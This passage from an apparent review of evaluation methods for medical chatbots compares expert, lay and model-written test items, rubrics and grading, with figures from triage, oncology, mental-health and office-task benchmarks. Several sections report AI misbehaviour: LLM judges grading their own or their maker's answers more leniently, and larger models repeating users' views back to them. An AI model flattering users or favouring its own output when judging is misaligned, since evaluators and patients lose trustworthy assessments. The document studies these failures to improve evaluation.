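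The researchers then separately asked the physician what the model had literally recommended in 15 contested answers and what it should have told the patient. The physician agreed with at least one judge about the model's recommendation in all 15 cases, but the physician's own choice of what to tell the patient fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore with the reference labels, and the judges' readings of the answers were usually defensible. The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as clinically safe.

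The physician also disagreed with the D label for asthma, and 28 of the original 33 misses depend on that label. This is one physician's view against that of three who worked from guidelines, and physicians often disagree about urgency. In defense of the label, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced peak flow (a measure of how fast a person can breathe out), which together suggest that breathing may soon fail. This is a strong argument for the version that includes those measurements, but the symptoms-only version omits them and keeps the label, so its D is harder to defend. All eight emergencies that the six models missed with the original prompts came from the symptoms-only version.

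The answer format changed the result even though clinicians wrote and labeled these items. Physicians also helped design the task, so the problem can't be explained simply by experts joining too late. A reviewer identified the weakness before publication and proposed the right experiment, but the review led only to a caveat in the paper, and the 51.6% figure did not change. Researchers had to collect new data to find out how much the format mattered.

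### What the replication leaves open about ChatGPT Health

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models through a programming interface rather than retesting ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. A consumer product may add its own instructions and safeguards. Since they ran only one of the 16 variants, their 16.7% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on that variant, which was one miss in four vignettes, or 25%. With so few vignettes, the two rates are hard to tell apart.

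The models also generated new answers for each format, so they may have given more cautious advice when they had to choose a letter. If so, the format changed the advice as well as the score. Asking each model to add a letter to a free-text answer it had already given would help separate the two effects.

Other evidence suggests that the format is not the whole explanation. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical sources before answering. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. Both products had to answer with a letter, so that requirement alone cannot account for ChatGPT Health's much higher rate. OpenEvidence was only slightly more cautious about mild cases, recommending unnecessary care to 68.0% of patients who could safely have stayed home,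 compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health.

### A psychiatric test in which the format mattered less

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on model-written items. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four urgency levels. One of the psychiatrists screened all 112 vignettes and rejected none. Another model then turned the vignettes into messages from the patient or someone who knew them.

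The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency. They were least accurate on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right, whereas ChatGPT Health had done worst on the mildest and the most urgent cases.

The researchers also changed the task by removing the definitions of the four levels and asking for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter. The share of emergencies correctly identified barely changed, from 94.4% to 96.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.9%. The effect on emergencies was much smaller than Fraile Navarro and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a single sentence that must include the timing leaves little room for a conditional plan. The messages were also long (a median of 564 words) and contained every fact needed for triage.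 In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, free-text answers were less accurate for vignettes without measurements, so the format may matter most when the model lacks information.

Changing the labels had an effect of similar size. The researchers had 50 clinicians rate the vignettes independently. For vignettes that at least 75% of the clinicians called emergencies, the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of trials, compared with 5.5% under the original labels. This difference could easily be chance because the confidence interval is wide.

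The psychiatric study also found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in similar ways but used different cutoffs between levels. Adjusting each chatbot's levels with rules fitted on one set of messages improved accuracy on reworded messages about the same vignettes, without reducing the share of emergencies detected. A chatbot with low accuracy may therefore rank patients well by how sick they are but use a different cutoff for "urgent". A physician is better placed than a crowdworker to judge whether that makes the chatbot unsafe, which depends on how its advice will be used.

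### Counting what the model leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures harmful omissions as well as harmful advice. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models suggested actions for each case, and physicians reduced the suggestions to 4,249 and checked that they were plausible. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, then rated the harm of taking each inappropriate action or omitting each appropriate one.

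Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. A benchmark that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of them and given a perfect safety score to a chatbot that recommended nothing. When Wu and colleagues counted omissions, they found that recommending nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

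The number of omissions depends partly on how strictly the grader reads. The LLM judge often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model or a physician might not treat as part of the question. Excluding any one category of action, such as counseling, changed the systems' ranking little. Strict grading is therefore more likely to affect whether a system meets a hospital's safety limit than which system looks safest.

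Wu and colleagues also changed the cases while keeping the right advice the same. For each case, specialists received 20 model-written changes, such as an addition to the patient's medical history, and picked 10 that should not affect the recommendations. Every model performed worse on the altered cases. An experiment like this needs experts before scoring begins, to judge which details are clinically irrelevant.

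### Putting a person between the model and the score

The tests described so far score what a model writes, but harm depends on what someone does with it. Bean, whose benchmark review appears in the first section, led a trial at Oxford in which lay people consulted language models about scenarios written by physicians. Healthcare Brew (2026), apparently referring to this trial, reported that general-purpose models triaged users incorrectly most of the time. The people, cases and models all differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable. When a lay user describes the case, the model may not receive the important facts even if the scenario is complete and accurate, because the user decides which ones to mention.

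Trained users also fail to use some of the information a model gives them. In a randomized experiment, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, but those with GPT-5.4 still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. A hospital that tested only the model would therefore have overestimated the quality of the plans its physicians would write with it.

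## Comparisons of who writes the items and the scoring criteria

An open-ended answer has no single correct label, so its score depends on the rubric and on who wrote the rubric. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring criteria from domain experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three requests to a chatbot in one of the two fields, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same.

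Everyone first wrote criteria after seeing only the request, then revised them or added new ones after reading three chatbot answers to it.

### Criteria written before and after seeing the answers

The dietitians started with specific requirements. For a question about breakfast cereal, one wanted the chatbot to recommend products with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein. Lay users cared more about layout, plain language and practical matters such as a full list of ingredients. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. For a question about Crohn's disease, one criterion was that the advice be clear, actionable and tailored to a 25-year-old woman with the disease.

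The table shows the average number of nutrition criteria on five themes, before and after the writers saw the answers.

| Theme | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of diets | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Referral to a medical professional | 0.4 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Understandable answer | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
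| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

Once the answers were visible, the three groups' criteria began to converge on features already in the answers, such as bulleted lists, worked examples and an encouraging tone. Some models included a cereal's sugar content in their criteria only after an answer had mentioned it, while a dietitian had included it from the start. Only the experts and lay users added criteria for things that were missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets. Some disagreements remained. A mathematics teacher wanted the hint to stop after one step, while a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the steps that followed.

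Experts who join a project late usually start from finished material, much as in the study's second phase. Szymanski and colleagues therefore advise having experts write criteria before seeing any output, then bringing them back afterward if the budget allows. The diet safety figures support this second step, since the dietitians thought of some dangers only after a chatbot had made the mistake.

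The evidence that seeing answers narrows an expert's thinking is weaker. Everyone wrote criteria from the request before seeing the answers, so a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to ask for them again. Some experts would have to start with the answers to show whether their thinking had narrowed or they were just avoiding repetition. The groups were also small. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the different criteria led to different scores, so the study cannot show that any safety conclusion would change.

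### What a different rubric does to the scores

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) compared scores under rubrics from physicians and from GPT-5, using 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Two oncology fellows (physicians training as cancer specialists) independently wrote a rubric for each question. Language models polished and merged the two versions, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth. GPT-5 separately wrote rubrics from the same guidelines and sample answers.

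GPT-5's rubrics gave 22 models an average score 17.9 points higher than the fellows' rubrics did. Eighteen of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking, but first place went from OpenAI's o3, with 82.3% under the fellows' rubrics, to Grok-4, with 95.2% under GPT-5's. A hospital that required 85% would have rejected every model under the fellows' rubrics and accepted at least one under GPT-5's.

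The fellows' lower scores may not be more accurate measures of safety. Their rubric for a question about high-dose vitamin C gave a point for stating the number of patients in each arm of a trial, which a patient hardly needs to know to stay safe. The rubrics also rewarded completeness more than accuracy. o3 had the highest score even though it made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other GPT models.

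Expert-written and model-written rubrics can rank models in a similar order overall and still disagree often about individual answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, ranked eight models' answers to each question, once with an expert's rubric and once with a model's. Even with the best automatic method tested, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.388 on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, and 0.516 on law and finance tasks. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports correlations of 0.331 to 0.545 between scores from model-written and human-written rubrics. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of this disagreement, which is probably why the order of models in Zhao and colleagues' study changed so little. But averaging doesn't help a team that needs to find the few answers that could seriously hurt someone.

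Who wrote the rubric mattered most on safety items in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), which measured how often LLM judges chose the answer that people had preferred in 1,147 pairs. With the same judge and procedure, human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points over rubrics that the judge wrote for itself. On the roughly 80 safety pairs, one method using Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones. Guessing would give 50%. The human rubrics specified when a model should refuse, which the models' rubrics often did not.

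Another of their examples resembles the triage problem. A user asked what 120,000 in savings would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewarded a calculation based on an invented rate. A triage test with a rubric like the model's might penalize a chatbot for asking about a symptom the patient had not mentioned.

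These gaps are probably larger than a typical dataset would show, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also compared people with models, so their results don't show how much a physician's rubric would improve on a lay person's. Still, a bad rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 55.6% to 42.9% on a test of LLM judges. Newer models may write better rubrics, but Tkachenko and colleagues, who have an interest in automating the work, still recommend that experts always review the results.

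### What 71 experts changed

In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened when experts reviewed model-written rubrics while the team was building the benchmark. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can complete office work, using assignments from simulated companies. A language model drafted the rubrics, and a model-based review looked for errors and gaps. Then 71 experts from eight fields, including clinical work and law, checked whether the criteria were professionally correct, contained redundancies and allowed for other valid solutions. The experts also looked for unrealistic tasks, missing inputs and leaked answers.

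The records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. That is about 12 for every 100 criteria, a substantial number given that a model had already reviewed the drafts. It is less clear whether the other 88% or so were good or whether the reviewers approved criteria that merely looked plausible, as the late reviewer of the headache item might. The count also leaves out missing requirements, which matter more for coverage and which the experts could report separately.

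After the expert review, the team adapted tasks and rubrics and selected criteria without another round of human review. The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria, and 12 of the tasks have only a model's review on record. Wei and colleagues did not score the agents with both the original and the revised rubrics, so the effect of the 3,842 recommendations on the results is unknown.

Another result suggests that expert judgment could matter a great deal in deciding how to combine the criteria into a score. The benchmark has two scoring rules. Under one, an agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion. The other gives partial credit, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra (50.7% against 39.4%) but earned less partial credit (67.5 against 76.1), so changing the scoring rule reversed the ranking without any change to the wording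 of the criteria.

Partial credit can also conceal serious failures. GPT-6 Astra met 88.8% of the critical requirements by weight, but missed at least one critical requirement in 20.8% of tasks. A hospital would need to know how often it misses one. The experts rated how important each criterion was, although models proposed some of the final ratings. In a safety test, physicians may use their time better by deciding which failures partial credit cannot offset than by refining the criteria.

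### Coaching crowdworkers while they write

Experiments on crowd-written items are older and come mostly from research on language understanding. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group received only instructions, and another also had to explain each question. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, the writers received feedback and only the better ones continued. Experts graded one group's practice questions. For the other group, the best crowdworkers took over the grading after the first round.

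The researchers wanted questions that were hard for models but that people could answer reliably. The table shows how far RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, two language models of the time, fell short of human accuracy on questions where all the checkers agreed on the answer.

| Group | Cost per question | RoBERTa's shortfall | UnifiedQA's shortfall | Questions with unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | 71% |
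| Written explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | 65% |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 59% |
| Expert feedback | $4.23 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | 58% |

Expert feedback worked best, and it cost less than crowd feedback even with the experts' time included. But the people who checked the questions disagreed more about those written with expert feedback. When the comparison was not restricted to questions with unanimous answers, expert feedback had only a small advantage over crowd feedback for RoBERTa and none for UnifiedQA. Written explanations did not help, partly because many were copied from one question to another or gave only trivial reasons.

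UnifiedQA was more accurate than RoBERTa on all four datasets, so the interventions did not change which model looked better. The experts in Nangia and colleagues' trial were also language researchers, so they contributed knowledge of how to build a test. The trial provides little evidence of what a physician would add to medical questions.

*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) tested another way to involve experts early. Linguists looked for gaps and biases in the first batches of items and added constraints while the crowdworkers were still writing. The resulting items were more reliably difficult and no lower in quality. Adding a chatroom where crowdworkers could talk to the linguists had no measurable effect. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) favors expert review of crowd-written items but warns that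 experts could steer a dataset toward too narrow a range of examples. If that happened in a safety test, expert review would improve the items but reduce their coverage.

### Items written by language models

Much of the later work replaces the crowdworker with a language model. An early example, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), used models to generate 154 datasets about traits such as political opinions and the desire for power. Crowdworkers who checked the items agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. Their agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct for these subjects, because most people can tell whether a statement expresses a political opinion. The result may not carry over to medicine, where far fewer people can tell whether a patient's message describes giant cell arteritis.

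Perez and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. This is a problem for some automatic rubric checks. The method in *Rubricon* deletes a criterion if a weaker model meets it clearly more often than a stronger one, on the assumption that the stronger model gives better answers. A criterion that penalizes flattery could therefore be deleted because it correctly gives the stronger model a lower score. Experts who review the rubric late in the process could easily miss the deletion.

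*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions well also write them well. Six to eight models wrote 16,669 items in medicine, mathematics, computer science and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A panel of at least ten models answered the items, and automated checks removed those that were ambiguous, had wrong answers or didn't follow the instructions. A model counted as a good writer if few of its items were faulty and the rest separated strong models from weak ones.

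Skill at answering items correlated only moderately with skill at writing them (0.37), though this estimate is rough because there were so few writers. The share of broken items ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model, and models with more broken items tended to write less informative items overall. A test may therefore seem difficult only because its items are badly written.

In the three medical sets, the checks removed between 7% and 12% of the items. The true share of bad items could be higher, because models did much of the checking and may miss errors they share with the writer. Zheng and colleagues also had two people audit about 150 items across the whole collection, but that sample is too small to find rare clinical mistakes.

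In safety testing, some teams now have people review items before they are fully built. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 212 tasks that test whether coding agents cause harm, such as leaking passwords. A language model proposed short outlines, and a model reviewer scored each one out of 30 for qualities such as realism. The team kept outlines that scored at least 24, discarded those below 18 and sent the rest to people, who could also overrule the model's decisions. A coding agent built the full tasks only after this review.

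Feng and colleagues argue that bad ideas should be rejected early, because a task's quality is largely set at the design stage and building the task takes far more resources than designing it. They did not compare this approach with review at the end. As in the ImageNet audit, the automatic filter can miss errors. A wrong but plausible outline can score 24 from the model reviewer and skip the routine human check.

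### Experts without training in item writing

People who know a subject well can still write poor questions about it. *The Quality of In-house Medical School Examinations* (Jozefowicz et al., 2002) collected 555 questions from examinations at three American medical schools and had raters score their quality from 1 to 5. Questions by writers trained by the National Board of Medical Examiners averaged 4.24, while those by other faculty, who taught the subjects they were testing, averaged 2.03. The schools did not assign the training at random, so the trained writers may already have been better, but the gap is too large to assume that a medical degree is enough. Subject specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for language models, and later audits found faulty items in it.

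*The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (Downing, 2005) also looked at who passed. Three raters classified the questions from four medical school examinations as sound or flawed, without seeing how students had done on them. On each examination, between 36% and 65% of the questions broke at least one standard rule of item writing. The flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound questions about the same material.

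The share of students who would have passed was typically 3.5 percentage points lower on the flawed questions than on the sound ones, and on one examination it was 35 points lower. Item writing alone could therefore turn a pass into a fail, even when medical faculty wrote every question. The flaws had little effect on the reliability of the scores, so the schools would not have detected the problem through the usual statistical checks.

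## Comparisons of who labels and grades the same medical answers

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) isolated the labeling stage by having different people and models grade the same answers to incomplete medical messages.

Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written rubrics, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models answered each one. An answer counted as safe if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as unsafe if it gave confident clinical advice as though the message were complete. The same four models then judged all 200 answers, except that a safety filter blocked two from reaching Grok. The table shows the share of each model's answers that each judge called unsafe.

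| Model that answered | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

The judges agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. But a hospital that allowed at most 20% unsafe answers would accept three of the models if GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and only Claude Opus 4.8 if any of the other judges did.

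The judges differed partly in average severity. GPT-5.5 labeled 16% of all the answers unsafe, while Grok labeled 28% unsafe. Compared with the average of the other three judges, GPT-5.5 was about 5 points more lenient toward other models' answers and 16 points more lenient toward its own. Equal leniency toward every model would not affect the ranking, but an extra 11 points for one model can. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the judge and last when Gemini was.

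The evidence for favoritism is suggestive but weak. GPT-5.5's second place under its own judging depends on a single answer out of 50. Afrasyab tested all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models, and the true pairing showed the strongest favoritism (p = 0.04, the lowest value this test can give). For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect could be due to chance. Each company also had only one model in the study, so a judge may favor a familiar writing style instead of its maker's products. Averaging across the four judges put GPT-5.5 third, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok, and the order stayed the same when Afrasyab left out any one judge.

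### LLM judges compared with clinicians

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labeled 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. One clinician called 48% of the answers unsafe, the other 30%, and Afrasyab 46%. Among the judges, GPT-5.5 called 16% of the same 50 answers unsafe, Claude Opus 4.8 20%, Gemini 28% and Grok 34%.

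All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians differed as much as the strictest and most lenient judges did. Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have been following defensible policies, with one wanting the model to ask questions before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. A hospital would have to choose between these policies before it could say which judges were too lenient.

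Adding more judges did not eliminate disagreement with the clinicians. Of the 31 answers that all four judges called safe, the stricter clinician called 26% unsafe and the other called 16% unsafe.

Faulty items don't explain the leniency either. The automatic deletion often cut a message off mid-word, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable or only asked for a text to be rewritten. Afrasyab identified 28 answers to messages that were clinical and truly lacked important information. On those, the gap between the judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 points to 29. The judges also agreed with one another more often on messages of this kind, even though they differed more from the physicians. However, Afrasyab did the sorting alone and was one of the three raters.

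The clinicians saw only 12 or 13 answers from each model, enough to show a difference in severity but too few to show whether they would have ranked the models differently.

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected enough expert ratings to compare rankings. They took 100 questions from a public counseling forum and gathered four answers to each, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers, five per answer, without knowing who or what had written them. Nine LLM judges then rated the same answers on the same scales.

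Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals did. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 1,000 conversations, where four LLM judges' scores broadly tracked the human ratings but were higher.

The rankings differed too. In the clearest example, all nine judges rated Gemini above GPT-4, while the professionals rated the two about equally. The professionals' averages on a five-point scale were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.72). The professionals rated Llama 3.3 highest of the three models, at 4.29.

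The judges did much worse on safety. Li and colleagues asked them to rate toxicity, which covered harmful, stigmatizing and dismissive language, and every judge gave every answer the lowest rating. They also asked the judges to copy out any toxic sentences. Of the 111 sentences that at least two professionals had flagged, seven of the nine judges found none, and the best judge found three. A hospital can't use identical scores to rank answers, though it could correct for a judge that is always one point too generous.

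Other grading errors depended on who had written the answer. As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 of the 75 factual errors that at least two professionals had flagged in the therapists' answers, but none of the 27 they had flagged in the models' answers. If a hospital used it to compare the accuracy of a chatbot and a therapist, the result would be biased toward the chatbot.

These judges are old, and they had to give ratings without explanation, which may have hurt their accuracy. GPT-5, the newest, found 8 of the 27 errors in the models' answers. The professionals often flagged different sentences, so the 111 toxic sentences are the ones they agreed on most.

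### Where lay raters fit in

An LLM judge may differ from experts because it has picked up the preferences of ordinary users. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, using 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. For each question, GPT-4 judged whether GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo had given the better answer. Ten dietitians judged the same pairs of answers about diet, and ten clinical psychologists judged those about mental health. Ten lay users also judged the pairs in each field.

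| Who is compared | Agreement on diet | Agreement on mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The judge agreed more with the lay users than with the experts, perhaps because companies train their models largely on lay people's preferences. Telling it to act as an expert slightly increased its agreement with the experts and slightly reduced its agreement with the lay users.

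In the written explanations, the judge tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on such judges, also describes them mistaking surface features for quality.

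Raters had to choose the better of two answers, so differences in severity can't explain their disagreements. But Szymanski and colleagues did not report which model each group preferred overall, so the effect on the ranking is unknown. The samples were also small. All the rates involving the judge are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with each of the 25 questions counting once. If so, the gap between 80% and 64% is four questions.

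Lay raters can also be stricter than experts. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians, members of the public and health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health between groups of people, look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model that is now several years old. All three groups rated answers to the same 240 questions, 140 of them mostly ordinary medical questions and 100 adversarial.

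Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity experts in 22.0%. When Pfohl and colleagues took the majority vote for each answer, members of the public reported bias more often than either expert group. The researchers suggest that these lay raters may have drawn on a wider range of experiences, or reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the knowledge to be sure. A hospital that allowed bias in at most 10% of answers would accept the model based on the physicians' ratings but reject it based on the equity experts' ratings. Both groups are domain experts, so a team also has to decide which kind of expertise is relevant to the harm it is evaluating.

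On seven datasets built to provoke biased answers, the physicians reported bias in 14.1% of cases and the equity experts in 12.6%. Because the equity experts were not stricter everywhere, a team couldn't estimate their rate by multiplying the physicians' rate by a fixed number.

Pfohl and colleagues also asked physicians and equity experts whether an answer from Med-PaLM 2 or one from its predecessor, Med-PaLM, was less biased. On ordinary health questions, physicians preferred the newer model in 2.9% of comparisons and the older one in 1.1%, and saw no difference in the rest. Equity experts preferred the newer model in 19.3% and the older one in 2.0%. Both groups ranked the models in the same order, but a team relying on the physicians might have concluded that the newer model was barely less biased.

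On nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine, equity experts leaned toward Med-PaLM 2 and physicians toward Med-PaLM. Nine questions are too few to establish that the two groups prefer different models, though the two professions might be expected to differ on this subject.

Both groups missed some errors. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have labeled the answer unbiased.

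### Can an expert's reference answer replace an expert grader?

A team could save money by having an expert write the correct answer to each question once, then paying a cheap grader to compare the models' answers with it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LLM judges on questions from finance, mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same answers with no reference answer, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written or corrected by people. The table shows the kappa between judge and analysts for two of the judges, including Qwen 2.5 7B, a small, cheap model.

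| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With a human reference, the small model, Qwen, agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own reference. GPT-4o did better when the judges had to choose the better of two answers (0.64 against 0.56 for Qwen), but human references still helped both judges. They helped most on questions the judge could not answer itself, which is probably where a safety team most needs a reliable grader.

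The judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, and human references also reduced this bias. A good reference may therefore correct the models' ranking as well as their scores, but Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers and did not report how the ranking changed.

A reference helps the judges only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong references also occur in practice. MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, came with references written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were incorrect or inconsistent.

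An expert may not need to write the reference. On the same questions, references written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people produced a kappa of 0.61, not significantly different from 0.69 with human references. This supports a form of late review in which experts check a model's answer key before anyone grades with it. Someone still has to write the correct answer when the model gets a question wrong, and those questions are likely to be the hardest. Writing each new finance question and its answer took about an hour.

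The result may not carry over to medical safety. Krumdick and colleagues wrote their finance questions to have one clear answer and dropped the 13% of model answers on which the analysts reached no verdict. The analysts could also see the human reference while grading, so an error in it could have misled both them and the judge.

If the physician's reference answer for the woman with headaches and an aching jaw is "same-day care", a cheap grader can easily check whether a chatbot recommended it. But the grader may still pass an answer that also tells her to stop taking her blood pressure tablets, because the reference answer doesn't cover them. Afrasyab's test is even harder to grade because many different replies to an incomplete message would be safe.

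Li and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this situation. Ten mental health professionals wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six specific faults, such as recommending a particular medication. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals checked each of the 1,080 answers for the fault its question was meant to provoke. Eight LLM judges did the same after receiving a definition of the fault and an example with the professionals' comments.

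The best judge had an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of real faults a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the judge missed half the faults and half its warnings were false. The judges had expert guidance on each type of fault but no reference answer to each question, so a more complete answer key might have helped.

More specific criteria might also help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that an earlier mental health study found little agreement between LLM judges and people partly because it used a ten-point scale and broad criteria not tailored to a condition. But the judges in Li and colleagues' experiment answered narrow yes-or-no questions and still did poorly.

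The cheap graders in these experiments were all language models. None of the studies gave crowdworkers an expert's reference answers and compared their grades with an expert's. A team that wants to rely on crowdworkers could run that comparison on a sample of its own answers, but it would need far more than a dozen answers from each model to show whether the ranking holds.

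## Studies of expert disagreement and adjudication

Checking a cheap grader against an expert is informative only if a second expert would give similar grades. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages involving ten kinds of risk, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and continued drug use, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. Four models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, produced 360 answers.

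Each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six covered quality, including empathy, correctness and boundaries (how clearly the chatbot explained its role and limits). Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rubric and comparing practice ratings.

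The psychiatrists still agreed poorly by Koo and Li's standard. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm.

In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Expert B asked whether the answer would lead someone to seek help or to close the chat. Expert C cared most about the user's cultural context and about whether the chatbot stated its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed over principles, so an average of their ratings reflects a standard that none of them holds. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, because it assumes that discussion can reveal a correct answer.

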